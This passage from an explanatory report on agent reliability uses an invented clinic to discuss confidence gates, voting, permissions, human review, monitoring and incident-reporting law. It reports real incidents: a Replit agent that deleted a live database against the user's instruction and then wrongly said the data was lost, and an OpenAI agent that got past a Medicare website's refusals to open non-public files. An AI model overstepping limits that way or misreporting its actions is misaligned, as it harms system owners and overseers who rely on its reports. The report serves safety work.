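A gate can also check individual steps. *How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?* (Grotov and Malykh, 2026) presents one for coding agents whose internal probabilities the operator can't see. A small second model, called a draft model, processes what the agent has written and measures how surprising each fragment is. A simple statistical model uses these measurements to estimate the chance that the next command will run without an error. The agent's reasoning and commands are measured separately because failing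 commands tend to follow unusually uncertain reasoning but are written with unusual certainty. If the estimate is too low, the scaffold blocks the command and prompts the agent to plan again.

The draft model's score ranked a working command above a failing one 77% of the time, compared with 57% for the agent's own stated confidence. On a set of software repairs, the gate cut the command failure rate from 21% to 15% and the text the agent processed by 14%, but the agent solved only 44% of tasks, down from 49%. The gate blocked 72% of the commands that would have failed and 14% of those that would have worked. Out of 100 commands, that is about 15 failing ones and 11 working ones, and a new plan doesn't always achieve what a blocked working command would have.

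Grotov and Malykh ran each test only once, so the drop in solved tasks could be partly due to chance. On a second set of data analysis tasks, command failures fell from 14% to 6% and the share of tasks solved hardly changed (64% against 63%).

These results provide little evidence about serious errors, because they cover only commands that fail to run, and a command that deletes the wrong table can run without failing.

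### Voting and shared errors

An operator can run the agent several times on each case and take the majority answer. Suppose each of three runs has a chance p of being wrong, the runs are independent, and wrong runs agree with each other. The majority is wrong if at least two runs are:

majority error = 3p²(1 − p) + p³

If p is 1%, the majority of three independent runs is wrong in 0.03% of cases. Suppose instead that all three runs share a fifth of their errors, perhaps because the record is misleading. The shared errors affect 0.2% of cases, and voting cannot remove them. Voting reduces the other 0.8% to about 0.02%, so the majority is wrong in 0.22% of cases, about seven times as often as with independent runs. Adding more runs could never bring the rate below 0.2%. If runs of the clinic's agent shared a fifth of their serious errors, voting would leave at least 2 per 10,000, which is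 twice the limit.

Measurements suggest that shared errors are common. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on whether to approve or reject factual claims, maths solutions, programs and answers to trick questions. Repeated runs of the same model had a median correlation of 1.00, and taking the majority of three runs brought almost no benefit. Openly available models from different families had an average correlation of about 0.6. These are correlations between underlying scores that Li and Hai inferred from the votes, so 0.6 doesn't mean that the models share 60% of their errors.

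Li and Hai also show that correlated voters have an error floor. If all voters are equally accurate and equally correlated, then however many there are:

lowest majority error = Φ(−Φ⁻¹(accuracy) ÷ √correlation)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a score into a probability. With 99% accuracy and a correlation of 0.6, the floor is 0.13%.

For voters that are 99.9% accurate, as the clinic's agent is on serious errors, the same formula gives a floor of about 0.3 errors per 10,000, which is within the clinic's limit. Assuming instead that runs share a fifth of their errors gives 2 per 10,000, which is over the limit. Neither assumption is based on data about errors this rare, so the clinic would have to measure how often its own runs make the same serious error.

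A simple majority is also not always the best rule. Li and Hai set the number of approvals required according to how harmful each kind of mistake is, which reduced losses by about 13% compared with a simple majority. Allowing for correlation reduced them by about 3 more percentage points. A clinic might require every run to approve a renewal if a wrong renewal is much worse than a needless referral. But the runs can still all make the same error, and if their errors are more correlated on bad cases than on good ones, a unanimous vote can be weaker evidence than it appears.

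Using models from different companies helps less than an operator might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. More accurate models, which an operator would choose for important work, also had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

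The same problem affects a model that checks another model's work. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grading model marked wrong answers as correct if they matched its own. It therefore overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that a majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but a vote can't identify which one. With 15 models, some of those right answers will also be lucky guesses.

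### A million steps without an error

Voting also enabled a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 mini, to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*). The player must move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for 20 disks takes 1,048,575 moves, and the model made all of them correctly.

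The scaffold treated each move as a separate task. It gave the model the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and asked for the next move and the position that would result. It repeated the request until one answer had appeared three more times than any other. It also discarded responses that were too long or in the wrong format, because these were more likely to be wrong.

If each vote is right with probability p, and all the wrong votes go to a single alternative, the right answer wins with a lead of k votes with this probability:

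p^k ÷ (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

If p is 99.9%, a lead of two votes results in about one wrong move in a million and a chance of about 35% of finishing the puzzle. Raising the lead to three reduces the errors to about one in a billion moves and increases the chance of finishing to 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so very long tasks remain feasible.

The puzzle suits voting unusually well because each step is tiny, the researchers supplied the strategy, and a program can tell whether two answers match exactly. The errors were also mostly random. When Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on 10,000 sampled steps, it never got the same step wrong both times. But a few steps were much harder than the rest for no obvious reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting.

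A prescription renewal has few of these properties. If a hospital letter is missing from the record, most runs may reach the same wrong conclusion, and voting then makes a wrong answer more likely. If p is 40%, the right answer wins a three-vote lead only 23% of the time. Voting could still help with small mechanical steps in a renewal, such as copying a dose from one form to another, though ordinary code would often do these more cheaply and without errors. Meyerson and colleagues accept that code could also solve their puzzle, which they used to test whether language models can carry out very long tasks.

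### Limits on what the agent can do

Gates and votes make a wrong action less likely, while limits on what the agent can do can rule out some actions altogether and reduce the harm from the rest. These limits work just as well when the model is confident and wrong, as long as software outside the model enforces them.

The most direct way to limit an agent is to narrow its permissions. The clinic could let its agent renew only a drug and dose that a clinician approved in the past year, and bar it from renewing insulin and blood thinners. Suppose those drugs, again 5% of renewals, account for 95% of serious errors. Barring the agent from them would cut its serious errors from 50 a year to between 2 and 3, and leave staff only 2,500 renewals to handle.

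The agent would then be within its limit, but patients might be no safer. If the staff's 10 errors a year are concentrated in the same drugs, staff would still make 9 or 10, and the agent would add its 2 or 3, for a total of about 12, slightly more than today. To know whether an agent is an improvement, the clinic has to compare it with staff on the renewals the agent would handle.

Operators can also make actions reversible. An agent can save a message as a draft instead of sending it, or mark a record as deleted while the system keeps a copy for 30 days. Some actions can be reversed only if someone else cooperates. Partnership on AI describes actions through another company's systems as conditionally reversible. A payment to a supplier might fall into this category, since recovering it could depend on the supplier's bank.

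Spending caps limit the damage from an error that repeats quickly. If a payment agent can send at most $500 at a time and $20,000 a day, a misread rule can't cost more than $20,000 a day, even if the agent handles 10,000 invoices. Small errors can still get through, because an agent that overpays every invoice by $1 might never reach the cap. The clinic could similarly limit each renewal to a 30-day supply, which would shorten the time a patient spends on the wrong drug.

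A delay gives people or other systems time to notice an error. Suppose a bank holds each payment for 24 hours and its nightly accounts check finds 80% of the wrong ones. The bank can then cancel those before any money leaves. Without that check, the delay would only make every payment a day late. Some work also can't wait a day, such as supplying insulin to a patient who has run out.

### The Replit database deletion

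In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database while Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur, was using the agent to build an application. Lemkin had told the agent to make no further changes without his permission. According to his public posts and press reports, the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and about as many companies. The agent told him, wrongly, that the data could not be recovered, but he restored it with Replit's rollback function. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones and add a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything.

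Narrow permissions would have prevented the deletion by limiting the agent to a separate copy or to read-only access to the live database. Lemkin's ban on changes was only text in the conversation, which the model could fail to follow.

Reversibility limited the harm because the rollback worked, but a user who believed the agent's statement might have given up on the data. People need to be able to find and use the recovery procedure without relying on the agent that caused the problem.

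A cap on the number of records one command can change would have blocked the deletion. A one-day delay before deletions became permanent would have preserved the data while Lemkin found out what had happened. A spending cap would have made no difference, since deleting data costs almost nothing.

Other measures look less promising here. Grotov and Malykh's gate checks for commands that won't run, but the command in this case ran. Voting might also have failed, since several runs given the same conversation and view of the database could have proposed the same command.

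### How many errors reviewers catch

The clinic could instead have a pharmacist approve every renewal. The rate of errors that reach patients is then:

errors that take effect = agent's error rate × (1 − share that reviewers catch)

If 1 in 1,000 renewals has a serious error, the pharmacists must catch 90% of those errors to meet the limit of 1 per 10,000. Studies of people checking AI output suggest this is hard.

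The closest medical parallel is a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*. Twenty primary-care doctors replied to patients' messages using AI-written drafts, four of which contained planted errors. On average, the doctors missed about two thirds of the errors, and they sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited.

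Wrong advice can also make experts less accurate than they would be alone. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Even among the most experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82% when the suggestion was right to 46% when it was wrong. Among the least experienced, it fell from 80% to 20%.

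Training people to use AI doesn't solve the problem either. In a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues gave diagnostic cases to 44 doctors who had completed a course on AI. Doctors who saw correct advice from a language model scored about 85%, while those whose advice contained errors in half the cases scored about 73%.

These studies probably understate how hard the reviewers' job is, because errors were common in the material reviewed. The clinic's pharmacists would see one serious error in every 1,000 renewals, and people get worse at finding things that seldom appear. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers search images for a target, as baggage screeners do. The volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) found a similar effect among radiologists, who missed 12% of cancers in a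 test where half the cases had cancer, but 30% when the researchers mixed the same cases into ordinary screening work.

The table applies these rates to the clinic's 50 serious errors a year. The tasks are very different from checking a renewal, so the last column is only a rough guide.

| Reviewers | Share of errors caught | Serious errors reaching the clinic's patients each year |
|---|---|---|
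| Doctors editing AI drafts | About 33% | 33 |
| Radiologists, cancer rare | 70% | 15 |
| Radiologists, cancer in half of cases | 88% | 6 |
| Rate the clinic needs | 90% | 5 |

Reviewers may also lose skill over time. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues studied colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI at four Polish centres. Doctors found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of these procedures before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may have caused part of the fall. But a clinic that relies on pharmacists as its last check should still have them handle some renewals without AI.

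### Designs that help reviewers

Having reviewers reach their own view before they see the agent's can reduce over-trust. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested designs that made people decide first, wait for the AI's suggestion, or ask for it. People followed wrong suggestions less often with these designs than when the suggestion appeared with an explanation, but they liked the designs less. For the clinic, the larger drawback is that a pharmacist who works out every renewal from the beginning saves little time by using an agent.

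Reviewers can instead concentrate on the riskiest cases. MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial of about 106,000 women, used AI to give each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist read the low-risk images and two read the high-risk ones, with the AI's marks to guide them. Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that this approach found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual system of two readers for every image, and reduced readings by 44%. This is strong evidence that people and AI can do better together, but because a person still looked at every image, it doesn't show that a gate can safely release cases that nobody checks.

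A model can also check a person's work. In a 2025 study of 39,849 patient visits in Kenya, the clinic company Penda Health and OpenAI had a language model check clinicians' decisions and warn them of possible mistakes. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it, though OpenAI had an interest in the result. Using software as the checker avoids the main weakness of human review, which is that people lose concentration when errors are rare.

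Airport screening machines insert images of fake weapons into the stream of bags, which makes targets more common and measures how many the staff notice. The clinic could also plant errors among live renewals, as it can when testing its grader, and remove them before they reach a pharmacy. If the pharmacists caught 29 out of 29, the clinic could say with 95% confidence that they catch at least 90% of errors like the planted ones. It would have to keep planting errors, because the catch rate might fall if it stopped.

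A second pharmacist could also help. If each caught 70% of errors independently, the two together would catch 91%, just enough for the clinic. The second pharmacist must not know what the first decided, and both must be able to see the information that reveals the error.

### Measures that fail together

Partnership on AI recommends layers of controls because no single control catches every error. The benefit depends on whether the layers miss different errors. Suppose the clinic's gate catches 70% of serious errors and a pharmacist reviews everything the gate releases. If the pharmacist catches 70% of the remaining errors, 0.9 per 10,000 get through, and the clinic meets its limit. But the errors that pass the gate are the ones that looked normal, and they may look normal to the pharmacist too. If the pharmacist catches only 40% of them, 1.8 per 10,000 get through.

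The table shows how three kinds of fault in the clinic's work might get past each measure. The entries are judgements based on how the measures work, and nobody has tested them on prescription renewals.

| Fault | Confidence gate | Voting between runs | Pharmacist's review | Ban on high-risk drugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random slip, such as a miscopied dose | Sometimes stops it | Usually stops it | Sometimes stops it | Stops it for those drugs |
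| Rule that the model always misreads | Seldom stops it | Doesn't stop it | Stops it if the pharmacist knows the rule and looks | Stops it for those drugs |
| Hospital letter missing from the record | Seldom stops it | Doesn't stop it | Seldom stops it | Stops it for those drugs |

The missing letter is the most dangerous of the three because the gate, the vote and the pharmacist all depend on the same incomplete record. Nothing in the record would make the model's answer less certain, every run uses the same evidence, and the pharmacist sees a renewal that matches the file. A second model from another company would have the same problem. The ban on high-risk drugs still works because it doesn't depend on the record being right.

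A check that uses different information is more useful here than another check of the same kind. The clinic could compare each renewal with the pharmacy's list of the patient's drugs, or hold every case with a recent hospital visit, as already proposed in its list of failures. It could then test all the measures together by removing letters from copies of old records, running those cases through the whole process, and counting the wrong renewals that get through.

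## Monitoring after release

Once the invented clinic lets its agent renew prescriptions for real patients, it has to check that serious errors stay within the limit of 5 a year and notice quickly if they rise. Even if the clinic found every serious error, it would need about a year on average to detect that the rate had doubled. If it also tracked a warning sign that is 100 times as common and doubles along with the errors, it could detect the change in about four days on average.

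### Counting serious errors as they occur

If the clinic compared its count with the limit only once a year, a worse agent might harm patients for months before anyone looked. Checking every month with an ordinary statistical test, however, makes a false alarm more likely. In the standard textbook case, checking the data ten times instead of once raises the chance of a false alarm from 5% to 19%.

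A sequential test allows for repeated looks. The best-known version is the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s and *AgentAssay* (2026) applies to agents' pass rates. The clinic could use it as follows:

1. Choose two rates to tell apart, here 5 serious errors a year (the limit) and 10 (a doubling). Accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 20% chance of missing a doubling, which statisticians call 80% power.
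2. Start a score at 0. Add ln(10 ÷ 5), or 0.69, for each serious error, because an error is twice as likely at the doubled rate.
3. Subtract 10 − 5 = 5 for each year of work, or 0.0137 a day, because quiet days are more likely at the lower rate.
4. Raise the alarm if the score reaches ln(0.80 ÷ 0.05), or 2.77. Clear the agent if it falls to ln(0.20 ÷ 0.95), or −1.56, and start again from 0.

The clinic would raise the alarm if the fifth error came within 50 days of the start, the sixth within 101 days, or the seventh within 151 days. It would clear the agent after 114 days without an error, and each error would extend that wait by about 51 days.

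At 10 errors a year, the score rises by an average of 10 × 0.69 − 5, or 1.93 a year. It finishes at 2.77 in 80% of cases and at −1.56 in the other 20%, an average of 1.91, so the test takes about a year. By then the agent has made about 10 serious errors instead of 5. If the clinic finds only half of the errors, the test takes two years. The test detects a larger increase in the error rate sooner, and at 50 errors a year the alarm would come in about five weeks.

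The 5% applies to each round of the test. A round lasts about 10 months when the agent is exactly at its limit, so false alarms would come about once in 17 years. *Detecting Object Tracking Failure via Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2026) defines a stricter guarantee, which keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 5%, however long the monitoring lasts. The clinic could get that by never clearing the agent and raising the alarm at 3.0. But without restarts from 0, the score would keep falling while the agent stayed within its limit. After two years at the limit it would average −3.1, and a doubling would then take about three more years to detect.

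A test tuned to detect a doubling of the error rate is also poor at detecting smaller rises. At 7.2 errors a year, the score stays level on average, and the clinic would clear the agent in nearly two rounds out of three. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) proves a general version of this result: if an agent's error rate stays between the tolerated rate and such a neutral rate, its excess errors grow in proportion to time.

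The same paper replayed two monitors on recorded runs of tool-using agents, in sequences of only four tasks. One monitor flagged 31 of 48 sequences, after an average of 2.68 tasks. The other flagged only 25, after an average of 2.36 tasks. The second looks faster because its average leaves out the sequences it never flagged. The paper concludes that over such short periods, statistical monitoring needs the support of access limits and checks on each action.

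Errors also come in clusters. If the agent misreads one new rule and makes five serious errors in a morning, the test raises the alarm at once. That is useful, but the five errors are not independent, and the clinic has only one fault to fix. Pan and colleagues analysed the self-driving test data from California and found that the monthly counts for two of the four companies varied two to three times as much as independent events would. Once they allowed for this extra variation, Waymo's apparent improvement over time was no longer distinguishable from chance.

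### Warning signs that come sooner

Suppose the scaffold compares every renewal with the pharmacy's list of the patient's drugs and finds 500 mismatches a year, most of them harmless. If mismatches double to 1,000 a year, the same test takes about four days, because evidence accumulates 100 times as fast. At the doubled error rate, the agent would make about 0.1 serious errors in that time.

This works only if mismatches double when serious errors do, which is plausible if an update makes the agent more error-prone in general. But if one new fault adds 5 serious errors a year, and each appears as a mismatch, serious errors double from 5 to 10 while mismatches rise only from 500 to 505. Even a test tuned to that small rise would take more than 75 years to detect it. A missing hospital letter might cause no mismatch if the pharmacy's list is equally out of date. Mismatches can also double without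 any harm, for example when a pharmacy starts listing drugs by brand name.

The clinic therefore has to show that the sign tracks serious errors before relying on it. It can review known serious errors and count how many came with a mismatch. If 18 out of 20 did, the true share could still be as low as 72%. It can also plant faults in a test copy of the agent, such as cutting off the hospital letters, and see whether mismatches and serious errors rise together. With only about 5 real errors a year, most of the evidence will come from planted faults, so the clinic should keep checking the link against real errors as they appear.

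*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), a paper on monitoring when true outcomes arrive late, describes statistical methods that remain valid under continuous checking. One of them tests specifically for changes that worsen performance, so that harmless changes don't trigger costly interventions. According to the paper, nobody had yet used these methods to judge whether an organisation has enough evidence for its decisions.

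Pan and colleagues list other possible signs, including changes in the incoming cases, tool errors, unusual sequences of tool calls, and how often the agent abstains or a person overrules it. If a pharmacist approves each renewal, the clinic should record both what the agent proposed and what the pharmacist sent, because the pharmacist's corrections could otherwise hide a decline in the agent's performance.

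### Where the counts come from

The test assumes that someone finds the errors. The table compares five ways of finding them for an agent that makes 5 serious errors a year. The detection rates are invented.

| Source | Assumption | Serious errors found per year | Average time to detect a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random audit | Pharmacists recheck 1,000 renewals | 0.1 | About 50 years |
| Complaints | Patients report 15% of serious errors | 0.75 | 6.6 years |
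| Risk-weighted audit | 800 of the 1,000 involve high-risk drugs | 1.5 | 3.2 years |
| Late outcomes | 60% cause visible harm, after three months | 3 | 1.9 years |
| Automatic grader | It catches 80%, and staff check what it flags | 4 | 1.2 years |

A random audit is almost useless for catching serious errors, but it gives an unbiased estimate of how often common ones occur. If error rates were at the clinic's limits, an audit of 1,000 renewals would find about 2 moderate errors and 10 minor ones. It can also find kinds of failure that nobody thought to look for.

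The risk-weighted audit concentrates on insulin and blood thinners, which again make up 5% of renewals and 95% of serious errors. As in its test before release, the clinic has to weight the results by group. Here it divides the number of errors it finds in each group by the share of that group it audited. If it audits 800 of the 2,500 high-risk renewals, each serious error it finds there counts as about 3. If it audits 200 of the other 47,500, each error counts as about 240. One unexpected error among the ordinary drugs would therefore dominate the estimate and be a reason to audit more of those renewals before drawing conclusions.

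Complaints take little effort to collect and can reveal errors missing from the clinic's list, but patients can report only what they notice. A patient who receives no insulin will probably call, while one who receives a slightly wrong dose may not. The number of complaints also depends on how easy it is to complain, so a new phone line could increase complaints even if the agent makes no more errors than before.

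Late outcomes, such as hospital admissions, come closest to measuring actual harm. But recent months always look better than they are, because some of the harm isn't known yet. If only 30% of the harm from last month's errors is known so far, 3 known cases suggest about 10 in total. An admission can also have causes other than the renewal, so someone has to investigate what led to it.

### Correcting a grader's count

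An automatic grader, often another language model, can check every renewal the same day. Its raw count is misleading because it flags some correct renewals and misses some wrong ones. If its catch rate and false-alarm rate are known, the correction is:

true error rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

Suppose the grader looks for minor errors and flags 1.6% of renewals. It catches 80% of minor errors and wrongly flags 1% of correct renewals. The corrected rate is (1.6 − 1) ÷ (80 − 1), or 0.76%. That is 76 minor errors per 10,000, so the agent is within its limit of 100, although the raw count of 160 is above it.

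The formula gives unreliable estimates for serious errors. Suppose a second grader catches 80% of serious errors and has a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. If it flags 260 of the year's 50,000 renewals, or 0.52%, the corrected estimate is 12.6 serious errors. If the false-alarm rate is really 0.51%, the estimate falls to 6.3, and at 0.52% it falls to zero. Measuring the false-alarm rate to within 0.01 percentage points would require testing the grader on about 1.9 million correct renewals.

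For rare errors, it is better to have a pharmacist read all 260 flagged renewals, which removes the false alarms and takes about 22 hours a year at five minutes each. If the pharmacist confirms 4 serious errors, dividing by the catch rate gives an estimate of 5 in total. Chance still affects such a small count, so 4 confirmed errors are consistent with a true average of anywhere from about 1.4 to 13 serious errors a year.

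The clinic has to measure the grader's catch rate with planted errors, because a random sample of unflagged renewals would almost never contain a serious error. The measured rate may be too high if the grader uses the same model as the agent, because the grader could share the errors the agent makes most consistently. The clinic should also keep the grader on a fixed version. If the vendor updates the grader and flags fall by half, the agent may look safer even though only the grader has changed.

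### What changes without notice

An agent's error rate can rise even if nobody at the clinic has changed the agent. The vendor may replace the underlying model without changing the product's name. The pharmacy may start sending doses in micrograms instead of milligrams. Doctors may write shorter notes once they know an agent will read them. An agent with persistent memory may store a wrong conclusion and reuse it.

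An agent's overall error rate can rise because its mix of cases changes, even if it is as good as before on each kind of case. In the clinic's example, the agent makes about 19 serious errors per 10,000 high-risk renewals and almost none on the rest. If a nursing home joins and the high-risk share rises from 5% to 10%, the overall rate goes from 1 to almost 2 per 10,000, which is over the limit.

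Pan and colleagues write that evidence for a reliability claim expires when the model, the tools or the body of documents the agent draws on changes, and that any affected part needs a new test. How much evidence the clinic loses depends on the change:

| Change | What happens to earlier evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | It no longer supports the error rate | Repeat the full test |
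| New instructions, tools or memory rules | It fails for every task they could affect | Repeat those tasks and a sample of the rest |
| More cases of a known kind | It holds within each group | Recalculate the overall rate |
| A new kind of case | There is none for those cases | Send them to staff until tested |
| New medical guidance | Old answer keys may be wrong | Correct the keys and grade again |
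| New grader | Error counts before and after aren't comparable | Measure its catch and false-alarm rates again |

The "sample of the rest" is meant to catch new errors that an unchanged average score would hide. The clinic also needs to know when the system has changed. It can require notice in the vendor's contract, record the model version with every renewal, and run a fixed set of test cases every night. A sudden change in the answers to those cases would suggest that the system has changed.

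### Re-testing, staged release and rollback

A short re-test can reveal whether a new version is much worse. *AgentAssay* gives the example of an agent that should pass 90% of its tests but might have fallen to 80%. A test of fixed size needs about 109 runs to distinguish the two rates, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing the fall. A sequential test needs about 52 runs on average if the agent is fine. If the agent has got worse, *AgentAssay* reports an average of 34, but its formulas imply about 54. Either way, the reduction is useful, but a test this small cannot detect a change in errors that occur once in 10,000 cases.

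For those errors, the clinic can reduce the work by comparing the two versions. It runs the new version on 30,000 past renewals that the old version handled, and a pharmacist checks only those where the decisions differ. If they differ on 2%, the pharmacist has 600 renewals to check, which takes about 50 hours, compared with 2,500 hours for all 30,000. If the new version made no serious error on those 600, the clinic can say with 95% confidence that the new version adds fewer than 1 new serious error per 10,000 renewals. The comparison misses errors that both versions make, so the clinic still needs its evidence about the old version, and the old version's errors and the added ones together must stay within the limit.

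Staged release means giving the new version a small share of the work first. At 5% of the clinic's renewals, it would handle about 208 in a month. If it made a serious error on 1 in 100, the clinic would have an 88% chance of seeing at least one, and the version would make about 2 errors instead of the 42 expected if it handled every renewal. But if its rate were 1 in 1,000, still ten times the limit, there would be an 81% chance of no serious errors that month. A first stage without serious errors is therefore good evidence against a gross failure, but it does little to show that the agent is within the clinic's limit.

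Rollback means returning to the earlier version, which may no longer be possible. The vendor may have withdrawn that version, or it may not work with a pharmacy system that has since changed. In either case, the clinic would need enough staff to handle about 200 renewals per working day. Rollback also doesn't undo past actions, so someone has to find every renewal the faulty version handled and recheck the dangerous ones. They can find these renewals by the version number stored with each one.

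The clinic should write its rules for suspending the agent before it needs them. For example, it could suspend the agent for the drug involved after one confirmed serious error of a new kind, and suspend it altogether after an alarm from the sequential test. Pan and colleagues recommend a response that grows with severity, from extra logging through a pause, a request for confirmation and a block to complete isolation. There is no accepted method for setting such rules. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) calls it an unsolved problem to turn monitoring signals into triggers for re-testing and rollback before an error spreads too far to trace.

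After the clinic fixes a fault, the new version counts as a different agent with its own failure rate. Pan and colleagues borrow a system from older industries called failure reporting, analysis and corrective action. Engineers record each failure, its cause and the repair, then compare failure rates before and after the repair. The comparison works only if the clinic also records how many cases each version handled.

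### The Medicare breach in Australia

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, and opened non-public files. Nobody noticed at the time. OpenAI was testing the unreleased agent internally on a question about public medical spending, without the usual safeguards of its public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The article draws on almost 100 pages of government emails and messages released on 23 November.

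The breach came to light after a July incident in which OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. That attack led OpenAI to review its agents' past activity, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The table shows the delays in Australian time, in which the breach happened early on 19 June.

| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
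| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it | 19 June to 12 August | 54 |
| From that record to an email to the Australian agency | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
| From the email to shutting down the website | 10 to 15 September | 5 |

The documents show only that OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August, so it may have found it earlier that month. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the second delay to "validating and investigating the facts". OpenAI then emailed a public inbox for security tips. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, saw the message almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email.

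OpenAI reported no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and Services Australia rated the impact as low. But the delays would have been just as long if the files had been sensitive, because nobody knew what the agent had done. The clinic's agent would handle about 12,000 renewals in 88 days.

At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach might never have become known without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also said OpenAI had learned to inform affected organisations even when it had only partial information. By then, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents and was spending over $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of records for more incidents.

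In September, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine why government systems had missed the breach (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026). The public still doesn't have a full answer. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that on 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of its review but did not release the full report. A minister said the report had found good protections in place, but that does not explain why they failed to detect this intrusion.

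OpenAI found the breach when it searched its records of the agent's actions, so earlier monitoring of those records might have caught it. Albanese said that the website had repeatedly refused the agent's requests before the agent found a way around the refusals. Software could look for a run of refusals followed by a success. Partnership on AI recommends this kind of real-time failure detection, in which automated monitoring follows an agent as it works and stops it or calls a person when something looks wrong. It warns that such monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent, and that a badly tuned monitor can overwhelm people with alarms.

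### Monitoring and reporting duties

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a written monitoring plan and to collect and analyse performance data throughout each system's lifetime. Spain's AI supervisory agency expects the plan to include logged indicators, automatic alerts, regular accuracy tests and training for supervisors, according to *AESIA's Specialised Technical Guides* (Mondaq). *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that the European Commission must publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

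Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the national authority. These include death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. Under the text adopted in 2024, the provider must report as soon as it establishes a link to its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The deadline is 10 days for a death and 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure. An organisation that uses the system must immediately tell the provider about a serious incident. For AI in medical devices, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights, because device law has its own reporting rules for harm to patients.

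It is unclear when these duties start. The high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system, but Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* lists Articles 72 and 73 as applying since 2 August 2026 to AI in some products, including medical devices. Both could be right if the two articles are formally in force but the rules that make a system high-risk are not. The duties would then have little effect yet. A provider should check the amended Act before relying on the later dates.

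The Act's coverage of agent incidents is also uncertain. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. In January, Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, objected that the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 was written for incidents involving a single system and a single event. They point to pricing programs in Germany's fuel market that reacted to each other and raised prices without any agreement between sellers. No single program would have caused a reportable incident, and separate reports on each program would miss the harm caused by their interaction.

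Some reporting schemes already exist that could cover agents, although nobody designed them for that purpose. Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of digital products to report severe security incidents within 24 hours of becoming aware of them, with a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report a month after that, according to Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). This could cover a security failure in an agent sold as a product, but not an ordinary error such as a wrong prescription. In the United States, makers of medical devices generally have 30 days to report a death or serious injury to the FDA, and this rule would apply to an agent that counts as a device.

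OpenAI has set itself deadlines of 6 business days to publish incidents that are ready for disclosure and 12 for those that need minor investigation, according to a news report quoted in the Australian documents. In Australia, notification is still at the companies' discretion, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The government plans to introduce a law in 2027, and ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) says it would require rapid notification of incidents, including "misaligned behavior", meaning behaviour that conflicts with the developer's intentions.

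Most of these deadlines start when a company learns of an incident. A 24-hour rule would have cut about 28 of the 88 days in the Medicare case, but none of the 54 days before OpenAI made its internal record. Each report from the clinic should also include the agent's version and the number of renewals it had handled, so that others can calculate an error rate.

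## Deciding whether to deploy

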